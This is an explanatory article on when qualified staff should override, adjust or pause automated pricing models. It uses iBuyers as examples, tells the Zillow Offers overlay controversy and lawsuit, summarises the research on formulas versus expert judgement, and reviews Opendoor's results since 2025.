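# When Qualified Staff Should Override or Pause Automated Pricing Models

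## Automated pricing, changed conditions and the ways staff can step in

Automated pricing uses a statistical or machine-learning model to set the price at which a firm buys, sells, lends or insures. A lender's model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their credit history, and the lender uses that probability to work out an interest rate. An insurer bases its price on expected claims, and a securities dealer bases its price on an estimate of what a thinly traded bond is worth. A pricing model is any model whose estimate of value or risk is used to set a price or make an offer.

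Firms like automated pricing models because they are quick, cheap and consistent. But developers build these models from past transactions, so when the market changes, that same consistency can lead a model to misprice thousands of transactions in the same direction before anyone notices. Firms therefore often give staff some power to change a price or stop the model. Researchers, managers and regulators disagree about when staff should use that power.

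The difficulty is easier to see with houses than with loans or bonds, because each house is expensive, slow to resell and different from the one next door. iBuyers are companies that use models to make quick cash offers for houses, which they then resell. Opendoor is the largest in the United States. Zillow, the property website, ran a rival iBuyer until 2021.

### From estimate to offer

The model estimates a house's resale price. The firm subtracts its costs, an allowance for risk and its margin, and offers the owner the rest.

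Opendoor's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the American securities regulator, describes how the company combines automated pricing with staff review. Its algorithms produce a valuation and a measure of confidence in it. Opendoor then deducts a 5 per cent service fee, an adjustment for the condition of the house, and a "spread", a further discount that depends partly on how certain the valuation is. Owners typically receive an offer within minutes, with limited human intervention. After the company has collected photographs, video or an inspector's findings, members of its pricing team review and finalise the offer.

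A hypothetical firm makes 1,000 offers a day, and owners accept 100 of them. It pays $350,000 a house, resells after 90 days and plans to keep a margin of 2 per cent (200 basis points), or $7,000. The model estimates that a typical house will resell for $382,000. Repairs, upkeep, finance and selling costs take $20,000. The firm also allows $5,000 for overruns and slow sales, which it expects to spend on average. Subtracting these amounts and the $7,000 margin gives an offer of $350,000.

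If all goes to plan, the firm earns $700,000 a day. An estimate only 2 per cent too high eliminates this margin, and the firm will not find out for three months because of the outcome delay, the time between setting a price and learning whether it was right. By the time the first day's houses resell, the firm has bought 9,000 houses for $3.15 billion.

Real delays are longer and vary more. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied American iBuyers' transactions and found that the companies resold about half their houses within three months and about three quarters within six, so the remaining quarter still had no resale price after half a year. Regulation causes some of the delay, because a buyer with a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration cannot complete the purchase until the seller has owned the house for at least 90 days.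 Opendoor also warns its investors that although new offers reflect changed conditions, the houses it already owns or has agreed to buy remain exposed to them.

### Two ways for conditions to change

Write x for the features of a house (size, age, location, condition) and y for its resale price. P(x) describes how common each kind of house is among those the firm prices. P(y|x), "the probability of y given x", describes what houses with given features sell for. Multiplied together they give the full pattern of houses and prices:

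P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

A distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. The change can come from the distribution of inputs, P(x), or from the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x).

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose the invented firm built its model on suburban houses from the 1990s, and owners of 1920s bungalows start asking for offers. The relationship between a bungalow's features and its value hasn't changed, but the model was built on very few bungalows, so its estimates for them scatter more widely. Expanding into new areas makes this kind of shift more likely. Opendoor expanded from a limited set of areas to nearly the whole contiguous United States in late 2025, and it lists limited historical data on unfamiliar markets as one of the risks to its pricing.

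Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the link between features and outcome. For example, after mortgage rates rise, a three-bedroom house sells for 4 per cent less than it did in spring, even though its features are the same. The invented firm's estimate is now about $15,000 too high, which turns its $7,000 margin per house into a loss of about $8,000. If nobody intervenes, the firm will lose roughly $75 million on the 9,000 houses it buys before its first resale.

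This kind of change is harder to see. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that data from before and after it can have the same distribution if one ignores the outcomes. The firm can see the bungalows in its incoming requests on the day they arrive, but it can see the 4 per cent fall only in sale prices.

Concept drift is also the kind of change that pricing firms should expect. Most pricing models run on tabular data, meaning rows and columns. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts image recognition, where changes in x dominate, with tabular data, where changes in the link between x and the outcome are prevalent because of missing variables and hidden confounders. In the mortgage example, a model without the mortgage rate among its features will suffer concept drift when rates rise. If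 the rate is included as a feature, the same event becomes at least partly a change in x, although a rate far above anything in the training data still leaves the model with no comparable examples.

Papers define concept drift differently, which can cause confusion. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for drift detection, defines it as a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes, which is the sense used above. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies the term to any change in P(x, y). The narrower definition suits pricing better because new kinds of house call for a different response than new prices for familiar kinds.

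The speed of change also matters. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes, among other patterns, abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, incremental drift, which is a slight change at every step, and recurrent drift, in which an old pattern returns. Drift can be abrupt when a large lender tightens its terms overnight, or incremental when a market cools by a fraction of a per cent each week. Seasonal changes are recurrent, and staff who forget this may mistake an ordinary autumn dip for the start of a collapse.

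### How offers that are right on average lose money

A pricing model can also fail when conditions have not changed. Owners know things about their houses that the firm does not, and they decide whether to sell. This can lead to adverse selection, the tendency of customers to accept offers that are wrong in their favour.

Suppose half of the invented firm's 1,000 daily offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The average error is zero, and on a test of average error the model would look perfect. Owners who receive a generous offer are much likelier to take it:

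| Offers | Made | Accepted | Result per house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too high | 500 | 85 | –$13,000 | –$1,105,000 |
| $20,000 too low | 500 | 15 | +$27,000 | +$405,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | –$7,000 | –$700,000 |

Each day the firm loses exactly as much as it planned to earn. It would break even only if no more than about two thirds of the accepted offers were too high.

An error of $20,000 on a $350,000 house, a little under 6 per cent, is realistic. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the economists behind the iBuyer study, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5 per cent can be enough to attract the owners of problem houses. Buchak and colleagues show in the study where such errors come from. Recorded features, together with postcode and quarter, explained over 80 per cent of the variation in iBuyers' prices but only 68 per cent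 in other sales. It seems that ordinary buyers also took account of things the records left out, such as the view, the state of the park and the neglected house next door. The iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the houses that were hardest to price.

Bidding lower on every house, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse because the owners of good houses are the first to walk away. Opendoor's chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said in Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the only owners who accept a large discount are "people who know things that you don't know". His company had bought 1,169 houses that quarter, about a third of the number a year earlier, and Inman (2025), a property news service, reported that he planned to make stronger first offers. Nejatian was defending a plan for growth, but in the economists' model, too, lower bids leave the buyer with a larger share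 of bad houses.

### What staff can do

An override replaces the model's price in a single case. For example, an analyst might notice a sagging roof in photographs of a house and cut the offer by $15,000. Overrides can use information that the model's features leave out, but they take time. At twenty minutes a house, the invented firm would need about 42 analysts to check every offer, but only four or five to check the 100 that owners accept. Delay can also lose the firm business. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a dealer that had perfect information but could not close quickly, its market share fell almost to nothing.

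An overlay adjusts the model's output across many cases at once, usually by management decision. If prices have fallen 4 per cent for all homes, taking 4 per cent off every estimate quickly corrects the error. If only flats have fallen in price, the same overlay underprices detached houses, so their owners decline the firm's offers and flats make up more of its purchases.

Staff can also restrict the model to cases that resemble its training data, and decline the rest or price them by hand. iBuyers appear to do this routinely. Even in cities where they were active, they bought none of the houses in the quarter that was hardest to price with standard valuation models. If the invented firm dropped a quarter of its offers, it would give up about $175,000 of planned margin a day, assuming owners accept at the same rate.

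A pause is a temporary stop to automated pricing, for the whole business or for one market or product. Pausing would cost the hypothetical firm $700,000 a day in planned margin if the model is sound, but save it about $800,000 a day if prices have fallen as in the mortgage example. Staff must usually decide whether to pause before they know which is true.

In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority groups overrides and overlays together as "post-model adjustments". It expects banks to show results with and without these adjustments, decide in advance when to remove them, and consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness point to a flawed model. If a model has significant deficiencies, banks should consider limiting its use or prohibiting it for particular purposes. According to the authority's *PS6/23* (2023), some consultation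 respondents objected that such restrictions may not always be appropriate, and the authority made its text on escalation less prescriptive.

### Who counts as qualified

Staff need three things before they can do any of this well: knowledge of the market, knowledge of the model, and authority.

Staff who override a pricing model need to know the local market, understand what the model already accounts for, and have the authority to act. Opendoor, for example, holds data on how close houses are to busy roads and power lines. An experienced local agent who takes $10,000 off for traffic noise, unaware that the model has already done so, deducts it twice. A data scientist would avoid that mistake but may not have heard that the town's main employer is closing. If neither of them can change an offer or halt a market, their knowledge won't affect prices. One person rarely meets all three requirements,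 so in practice a team often has to.

Supervisors also require those who review models to be independent. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who have enough expertise and independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. A regional manager whose bonus depends on the number of houses bought may know the market, understand the model and have full authority over prices, but still be the wrong person to judge whether buying should stop.

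The guidance is a useful benchmark for house buyers, but they are not required to follow it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize even those banks merely for departing from it.

### Where opinions divide

Four views compete on how firms should use these powers:

- Staff should follow the model, because their changes add more error than they remove, and should put their effort into improving it.
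- Qualified staff should change individual prices, because a person who has examined a case has information that no feature records.
- Firms should fix limits in advance, meaning thresholds that trigger a review, a restriction or a pause when crossed, and give someone the power to stop, because judgement under commercial pressure comes too late.
- Firms should not rely on human oversight at all for their safety, because people seldom catch a failing model in time, and should keep their exposure small enough to survive without a rescue.

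Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for overrides depends on whether human changes improve prices on average, counting the changes that made prices worse. Limits are of little use unless a firm can detect a change in conditions before the outcomes are known. Whether to pause while staff look for the fault depends on whether waiting would do more harm than carrying on. Every view that gives people a role also assumes a working escalation path, which is an agreed route, with time limits, for getting a warning to someone with the authority to act on it.

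## Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2026: who overruled the pricing model

Zillow Offers, Zillow's house-buying arm, opened in April 2018 and stopped signing new contracts in October 2021. Zillow said it closed the business because it could not predict house prices accurately enough. Investors who sued the company blamed its managers, alleging that they had raised offers well above the prices that the model and the company's own analysts recommended. The case is a warning about either relying on a model in a fast-moving market or letting managers override one, depending on whose account one accepts.

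The figures for purchases, profits and losses come from Zillow's public statements. Accounts of what happened inside the company come mostly from the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which draws on press reports and on former employees identified only by number. No judge or jury has decided whether those accounts are true. Zillow says it disclosed its use of manual overlays in November 2021, so their existence is not in dispute, but claims about their size, their purpose and the damage they did remain unproven.

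### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow's Zestimate model estimates the current value of more than 100 million American homes, and owners can look up the figure on the company's website. In the early years of Zillow Offers, an owner who liked the figure could ask for an offer. According to the complaint, pricing experts then adjusted the estimate, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow based its initial offer on the adjusted estimate and these predictions. If the owner wanted to proceed, a team inspected the house, and Zillow deducted repair costs to reach a final offer.

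The offer therefore depended on estimates of what the house was worth that day and how prices would move before resale. Zillow could lose money if the second estimate was wrong, even if the first was right.

When the pandemic began in early 2020, Zillow stopped buying homes. It announced in May that it would start again, and by August it was buying in all 24 of its previous markets. Despite the pause, its share of the iBuyer market rose from about 15 per cent in 2019 to about 25 per cent at the end of 2020, according to the investors.

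On 25 February 2021 Zillow automated more of its pricing by making the Zestimate on its website a live first offer for qualifying houses in some markets. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), an early order in the investors' lawsuit, describes the change as eliminating the pricing expert's involvement and making Zillow more reliant on its algorithms. Analysts still priced other houses throughout the year. By June the live offer covered about 900,000 houses in 23 markets.

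Executives had evidence for their confidence. Stan Humphries, the chief analytics officer, said that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the price was within 1 per cent of Zillow's offer. But this test left out every house Zillow bought, where adverse selection would have shown up.

### A model that lagged a rising market

Zillow planned to make its money from fees and related services, such as title insurance, rather than from reselling houses at a large profit. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors that the company aimed to keep its return on each house within 200 basis points of zero while it expanded. He called this range a guardrail, and a large profit would breach it just as a large loss would.

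Zillow reported returns before interest above the upper limit for two quarters in a row, with 668 basis points in the last quarter of 2020 and 549 in the first quarter of 2021. The company attributed much of this to the strong housing market and some to lower costs.

Zillow was making high profits per house but buying fewer houses than it wanted. It bought 1,856 in the first quarter of 2021, barely more than the 1,789 it bought the quarter before. Parker said on 4 May that this was "not quite at the pace we planned", and that the company was still refining its models to catch up with accelerating prices. A former employee who attended monthly planning meetings told the investors that the company had concluded it was "under-modeling" price growth, so that it earned too much on each house and won too little of the market. The investors also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that a senior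 vice-president described the shortfall as "code red" at a meeting that spring, with Zillow falling behind Opendoor.

This was concept drift with prices rising instead of falling, so the model's offers were too low. Owners refused them. The error made each purchase look better, and the harm showed up only in the purchases Zillow missed.

The guardrail revealed the problem, but late, because the spring returns reflected offers made months earlier. The second-quarter return was 576 basis points, still almost three times the upper limit, although managers had allegedly begun to raise offers sharply by the end of that quarter. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, was still quoting that figure at an investor conference on 13 September. Anyone relying on it would have thought Zillow could afford to bid higher well after it no longer could.

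### The overlays

Zillow responded publicly on 15 June by releasing a new version of the Zestimate, based on a neural network, which it said would react more quickly to market trends.

The investors allege that managers had meanwhile started adding money to the model's prices. Employees called the effort Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. The former employee from the planning meetings said the first of these additions, or overlays, took effect around the end of May or beginning of June and raised offers by about 400 basis points on average. He believed the overlays totaled 700 or 800 basis points by July, varying by region. He said that Zillow added the overlay to the price in the analysts' spreadsheet and left its algorithms unchanged.

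His figures allow a rough check against the guardrail. If resale prices had kept exceeding the model's predictions by as much as they did in the first quarter, when the return was 549 basis points, an overlay of 400 would have cut the return to about 150, inside Zillow's target range. An overlay of 700 to 800 would have produced a loss of about 150 to 250, close to the lower limit or beyond it. So the first overlay looks like a reasonable correction for a known error, while the later ones made sense only if prices accelerated again.

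The new Zestimate may have made matters worse. Zillow said it responded to rising prices faster than the old model. If so, an overlay designed to make up for the old model's slowness would have counted some of the same growth twice.

Another former employee, an analyst who priced houses, described an add-on called the Offer Calibration System, or OCS. He first saw it around March 2021, when it added about $10,000 to an offer. The amounts grew, and the largest he remembered was $100,000. On one house that he had priced at $800,000, the system added $75,000. He could change other values in his spreadsheet but not this one. He said the add-on appeared in about 10 per cent of offers at first, in almost half by the summer and in 90 per cent by September.

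According to that account, analysts could still correct the model's estimate of a house but could not change the amount added afterwards, so they lost most of their influence over the price.

One of the two employees said the increases began in March and the other said late May, perhaps because they were describing different parts of the same scheme. The employee from the planning meetings recalled the OCS as one component of a larger "gross pricing overlay".

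Zillow also made its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs. One former employee said the average renovation in his area fell from $8,000–$10,000 to about $4,500. Another heard that the company had cut contractors' rates by about 20 per cent. Contractors began to refuse the work just as purchases surged. One south-eastern market normally had about 300 houses under renovation at a time, but about 700 were waiting for renovation in June and about 1,000 in September. The wait added holding costs and lengthened the outcome delay.

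The overlays, if their purpose was volume, achieved it. Purchases doubled in the second quarter and more than doubled again in the third:

| Quarter | Houses bought | Result Zillow reported |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 1,789 | Return of 668 basis points on houses sold |
| Q1 2021 | 1,856 | Return of 549 basis points |
| Q2 2021 | 3,805 | Return of 576 basis points |
| Q3 2021 | 9,680 | Write-down of $304 million |
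| Q4 2021 | 8,594 | Expected loss of $240 million to $265 million |

The employee from the planning meetings said Project Ketchup unofficially ended around August, once Zillow was on course to meet its annual target, but he did not think anyone removed the overlay. The British rule that banks should decide in advance when an adjustment will end addresses this risk.

### What the analysts were told

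Analysts noticed the effect on their prices and complained. The analyst who described the OCS said he told his manager that it was distorting valuations, and that she never followed up. His colleagues raised the same objection with the machine-learning team on Slack. He said the team was "completely adamant" that the system was working as it should and that the amounts were correct.

However, a former employee in the south-east said that managers at regional meetings from May onwards described the overpayment as intentional and said it came from Zillow's leadership. When the employee from the planning meetings asked his superior whether the company was worried about overpricing, the superior said it was willing to take more risk.

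These answers point to different failures. If the machine-learning team was right about what the OCS did, the dispute was over a forecast and could have been settled by checking resale prices. If the regional managers were right, the analysts were reporting something their superiors already knew and had accepted. More evidence about individual houses would then have changed nothing, because the disagreement was over how much the company should pay for market share.

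Zillow asked the analyst to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days and explain why. He said he always concluded that the house would have sold at his price and that the add-on was to blame. His evidence has weaknesses, because he was judging his own valuations, his performance rating depended partly on their accuracy, and he reviewed only houses that had not sold in that time. Some owners would also have rejected his lower price. The right test is to compare the model's price, the analyst's price and the eventual sale price across all houses, and Zillow had the data to do this.

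### The pause and the closure

A former employee recalled that Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, talked in July or August about slowing or stopping purchases to clear the backlog of renovations. The company kept buying until October.

By then outsiders could see part of the problem from public listings. On 4 October analysts at RBC Capital Markets pointed to price cuts on Zillow's houses in Phoenix and warned that the company probably still held many houses it had overpaid for. On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it would sign no new contracts for the rest of the year. It cited a renovation backlog and a shortage of capacity, and did not mention overpayment.

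The pause stopped new contracts, but Zillow still had to honor the ones it had already signed. It bought another 8,594 houses in the fourth quarter, almost as many as in the third, and the investors attribute these purchases to those contracts. Sellers could choose a closing date up to 90 days after accepting an offer, which helps explain why the purchases took so long to stop.

At the end of October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed 66 per cent of its houses for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5 per cent. In Phoenix the share was 93 per cent. Zillow announced on 2 November that it would close the business and lay off a quarter of its workforce. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, reports a $304 million write-down on houses bought in the third quarter and an expected loss of $240 million to $265 million on those bought in the fourth.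 The write-down and the upper estimate add up to the $569 million that the same district court cites in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), its later order in the case. In each quarter, the loss averaged around $30,000 per house bought.

### A bad forecast or a bad overlay

When Zillow closed the business, it blamed the model, saying that it had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices" and that the error rate of its pricing algorithm had proved far more volatile than it expected. The Ninth Circuit quotes both statements in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). The public figures give this explanation some support. Before any of the alleged overlays, the company's returns were already far outside its own range, because prices had risen faster than the model predicted. Zillow was aiming for a margin within 2 per cent of zero on houses it would hold for months, which required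 more accurate forecasts.

The investors say managers chose to pay too much. They cite *Business Insider*, which reported that employees blamed overexuberant managers more than the algorithm. Purchases rose sharply when the overlays allegedly did, which is consistent with this explanation, as is the analysts' complaint that their own lower prices were no longer taken into account.

The size of the losses suggests that neither explanation is enough. In early November Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted about $2.8 billion for some 7,000 houses, or $400,000 each. A loss of about $30,000 on a house at that price is nearly 8 per cent, a swing of about 13 percentage points from the 5.5 per cent return in the first quarter. Overlays of 7 or 8 per cent would explain a little over half of that swing. Weaker price growth than Zillow had counted on, holding costs and skimped repairs could plausibly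 explain the rest. The calculation is crude, because a write-down and a return on sales measure different things and because the overlay figure comes from one unnamed employee's recollection. But it fits a sequence in which the model first missed a rise in prices, managers then compensated with overlays that grew too large, and prices did not rise enough to cover them.

The analyst who complained about the OCS believed that its values reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. He could give no specific basis for this belief, and the employee from the planning meetings thought that the pricing team set the values. If the analyst was right, at least one of the alleged overlays was itself a model's forecast, and managers let it overrule both another model and the human experts. That would also help explain why the machine-learning team insisted that the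 system was working.

The original model was wrong in the spring of 2021, and on the figures above a modest adjustment would have improved its prices, so Zillow is not a simple case of people interfering with a good model. The stronger criticism of the managers is that they allegedly kept increasing the adjustment while measuring success mainly by the number of purchases, which rises whenever a buyer overpays.

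Zillow rejects the claim that it used overlays to buy market share. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the overlays as manual adjustments to its pricing algorithms "to improve their accuracy". Zillow also denies misleading anyone. KSL, a Utah news outlet, quotes Zillow's lawyers as saying that the company entered a new line of business, disclosed the risks, and found that the business "simply did not work out".

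### The lawsuit

Shareholders sued in November 2021, after Zillow's shares had fallen by about a third in two days. They claimed that executives had misled the market, not that overpaying for houses was itself an offence. In a letter of 5 August 2021, Zillow had linked its record purchases to progress in strengthening its pricing models. The shareholders said this was misleading because the overlays had produced the increase in purchases.

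In December 2022 the district court let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the facts alleged in a complaint are true, so the order confirms none of them. In August 2024 the court allowed the shareholders to sue as a class covering people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. Zillow appealed, and the court put the case on hold in November 2024 during the appeal, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Zillow's financial filings.

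On appeal, Zillow argued that its announcements in the autumn of 2021 had not corrected its earlier statements, because it did not reveal the manual overlays until 9 and 17 November, after the period covered by the class. On 26 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the lower court's decision to let the case go ahead as a class action. It held that the announcements had given investors new information about Zillow's difficulties with pricing, and suggested that the earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired". The court did not rule on fraud or on who was responsible for the prices.

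The Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing in January 2026. On 5 October, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

On 28 October Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the shareholders' class action. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, that the company admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurance to cover about $48 million. That would leave Zillow to pay roughly $164.5 million itself. Part of the settlement will go to the shareholders' lawyers. The agreement needs a judge's approval, and Hagens Berman had not yet asked for preliminary approval when it announced the settlement. Class members will be able to object or opt out.

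In July, a judge had scheduled the trial for September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*). If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial, and the former employees will not be cross-examined on their accounts of the overlays.

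## The case for following the model

Zillow's managers had good reason to think their model was too slow in the spring of 2021. On the view that staff should follow the model, they were right to release a new version that June but should not have added money to its prices. Under this approach, staff who think a price is wrong report the reason but keep using that price until a new version is ready. Developers add the missing information or retrain the model on newer sales, then test the new version on past transactions before the firm uses it.

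Most of the evidence for following the model comes from psychology, where researchers have compared formulas with experts for seventy years. Opendoor has also been running something close to a commercial trial since September 2025.

### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will pass a course. Either a clinician judges the facts of a case, or a statistician puts them into a formula that gives each one a fixed weight. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well.

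Later research mostly agreed. Grove and Meehl's 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, drew on 136 studies and concluded that the formula was almost always as good or better. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinician was more accurate in no more than 5 per cent of them. In 2000 *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

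Experts often matched the formula's accuracy. That is still a good reason for a firm making 1,000 offers a day to use the formula, because the firm would otherwise pay dozens of analysts to reach the same accuracy more slowly.

The usual explanation is that people are good at gathering facts but worse at combining them. An analyst might take $10,000 off for a busy road in the morning and $15,000 off for a similar road in the afternoon. Suppose the analyst weighs everything as the model does on average, but with this kind of inconsistency. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the price, and the inconsistency adds an independent error of 3 per cent, the analyst's total error is:

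√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 per cent

To match the model, the analyst would need enough extra information to cut the first figure from 5 to 4 per cent, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Inconsistency is particularly expensive for a house buyer because adverse selection stops the errors from cancelling out.

Staff who follow the model still have plenty to do. They can inspect the roof, photograph the neglected house next door and record what they find in a standard form, and the model can estimate how much each fact should affect the price. If staff keep recording a fact that the model doesn't use, developers can add it. The correction then applies to every house, and the firm can check whether it made prices more accurate.

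### Broken legs

Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but a broken leg is so decisive that anyone who hears about it can see the prediction is wrong.

For a pricing analyst, a lorry hitting the front wall after the inspection is a broken-leg case. A dated kitchen is not, because thousands of houses have one and a model can learn how it affects the price. Most reasons an analyst might give for changing a price fall between these two, and the case for following the model depends on people too readily treating them as broken-leg cases.

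Even a fairly careful analyst can lose money this way. Suppose 10 of the invented firm's 1,000 daily offers are for houses with a hidden defect that lowers their value by $30,000, and an analyst who reviews every offer catches 9 of the 10 defects. The analyst also sees defects that aren't there in 10 per cent of the other 990 houses, and cuts those 99 offers by $30,000 too.

If one in five owners of a defective house would have accepted the original offer, each catch saves the firm $4,600 on average, a fifth of the $23,000 it would have lost by buying the house. Each false alarm costs $700 on average, because the firm gives up a one-in-ten chance of earning its usual $7,000 margin. The catches save $41,400 a day and the false alarms cost $69,300. Before wages, the overrides save more than they cost only if the analyst wrongly cuts the offers on fewer than about 6 per cent of the sound houses.

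The analyst may never notice the problem. Missed defects show up as losses when the firm resells, but when the owners of sound houses sell to someone else, the firm learns what it lost only if it tracks those sales.

Experiments suggest that people are quick to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants forecasts by an algorithm, by a person, by both or by neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although the person's forecasts were worse. This was true even of participants who had seen the algorithm outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both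 make the same mistake.

Staff at a pricing firm constantly see the model's mistakes, and sometimes see little else. The Zillow analyst who reviewed houses that had failed to sell, for example, saw almost entirely bad outcomes. Anyone in that position would probably think less of the model than its full record deserved.

However, the experiments measured whether people chose to rely on an algorithm, not how often professionals mistake an ordinary fact for a decisive one. The participants were wrong to switch because the algorithm was better, but losing confidence quickly would help someone watching a model that had just stopped working. Field studies of staff changing real prices are a more direct test.

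The same researchers later found a simple way to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A firm could therefore let analysts adjust the model's price by up to, say, 1 per cent, and accept a little extra error so that they will use the model. But this also suggests that analysts sometimes change a price more because they want a say in it than because they have information the model lacks.

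### Opendoor since September 2025

Kaz Nejatian became Opendoor's chief executive in September 2025. On the earnings call that November, he said the old company had thought of itself as "an asset manager trying to predict the economy", and that the new one believed machines were better than humans at pricing assets. His predecessors had offered owners less to protect the company from a weak market. He said he wanted the business to be like a market maker, a dealer that earns a small margin on many trades, rather than a trading desk that bets on the direction of prices.

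Nejatian cut Opendoor's average spread, the discount built into each offer, and made it vary more from house to house. He said the company had previously spread its discount evenly across houses. It would now bid strongly for houses it expected to sell quickly and be more careful with the rest, using models that estimate what a house is worth, how uncertain that valuation is, and how long the company will hold the house.

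Nejatian also took people out of the process. He said that until mid-October 2025, up to 11 employees handled a house before the company signed a contract to buy it. In "many of our flows" there was now only one, whose job was "to audit the machine". The Motley Fool's *Opendoor (OPEN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) has the same wording. The figure covers every step up to the contract, so it does not mean that 11 people used to set each price. Nejatian separately said that Opendoor was using AI for almost 750 assessments of houses' condition a week, and that each took about 10 minutes, down from close to a day.

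Opendoor's accounts are consistent with a leaner process, but they show a smaller saving than the headcount suggests. Opendoor (2026) reported operations expense of $3,000 for each house it bought in the second quarter of 2026, down from $8,400 a year earlier. Multiplying by the number of houses gives a total of about $13 million, compared with $15 million the year before. Most of the fall per house therefore came from spreading roughly the same total expense over two and a half times as many houses.

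Opendoor's house purchases rose from 1,169 in the third quarter of 2025 to 4,378 in the second quarter of 2026, but the starting point was unusually low. The company had bought 3,504 houses in the third quarter of 2024 (Meenan, 2025, *Opendoor Floats Plan to ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call*), so the increase from that quarter was about 25 per cent.

The table shows the company's results for Nejatian's first few quarters. Contribution margin is revenue minus the costs directly tied to buying and selling houses, before fixed costs such as head office are deducted.

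| Quarter | Houses bought | Contribution margin | Gross margin | Listed over 120 days | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 51% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 33% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 10% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 5.8% | 9.7% | 9% | $162 million |

Opendoor's net losses are a poor measure of its pricing. Larsen (2026), in *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report*, attributes $933 million of the fourth-quarter loss to paying off debt. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor's adjusted net loss was only $30 million. Share-based pay probably explains much of the difference between that figure and the unadjusted loss, since the company expected to spend about $110 million on it in the following quarter.

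The margins are better evidence, and they improved a good deal. The share of Opendoor's listed houses that had been on the market for more than 120 days also fell; for the market as a whole, that share was 27 per cent in the second quarter. Buying many new houses lowers the share of old ones, but it cannot fully explain the fall, because the number of old listings also dropped, from roughly 1,600 in September 2025 to 490 in June 2026, if the percentages are applied to Opendoor's full inventory. Opendoor had been deliberately clearing its old stock, which reduced its margins in late 2025 and made the later improvement look larger.

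Early results for a pricing model can also look too good because the best houses sell first. In February, Opendoor (2026) reported that the houses it had contracted to buy in October 2025 were on course for the best contribution margin of any October in its history, when just over half of them had been sold or had a buyer. By May, the company was making a similar claim in its *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) about all the houses it had bought for cash from October to January, but it left the pandemic years out of the comparison.

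After Zillow, Opendoor's rapid growth raises the worry that it is paying too much for houses. Nejatian addressed this on the second-quarter call in August 2026, where Opendoor (2026) presented a chart of owners who had asked for an offer and then either sold to the company or listed their house. At any given spread, far more of them were choosing Opendoor than before, and he concluded that the company was not paying above fair prices.

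The chart supports that conclusion only if the valuations are right. Opendoor measures the spread from its own estimate of a house's value, so if the estimate is 4 per cent too high, the offer is too generous but the recorded spread looks normal. More owners would then accept at the same spread, which is what the chart showed. A better product or a weak market in which owners had fewer alternatives would have the same effect. Opendoor could use resale prices to distinguish these explanations, but only months later.

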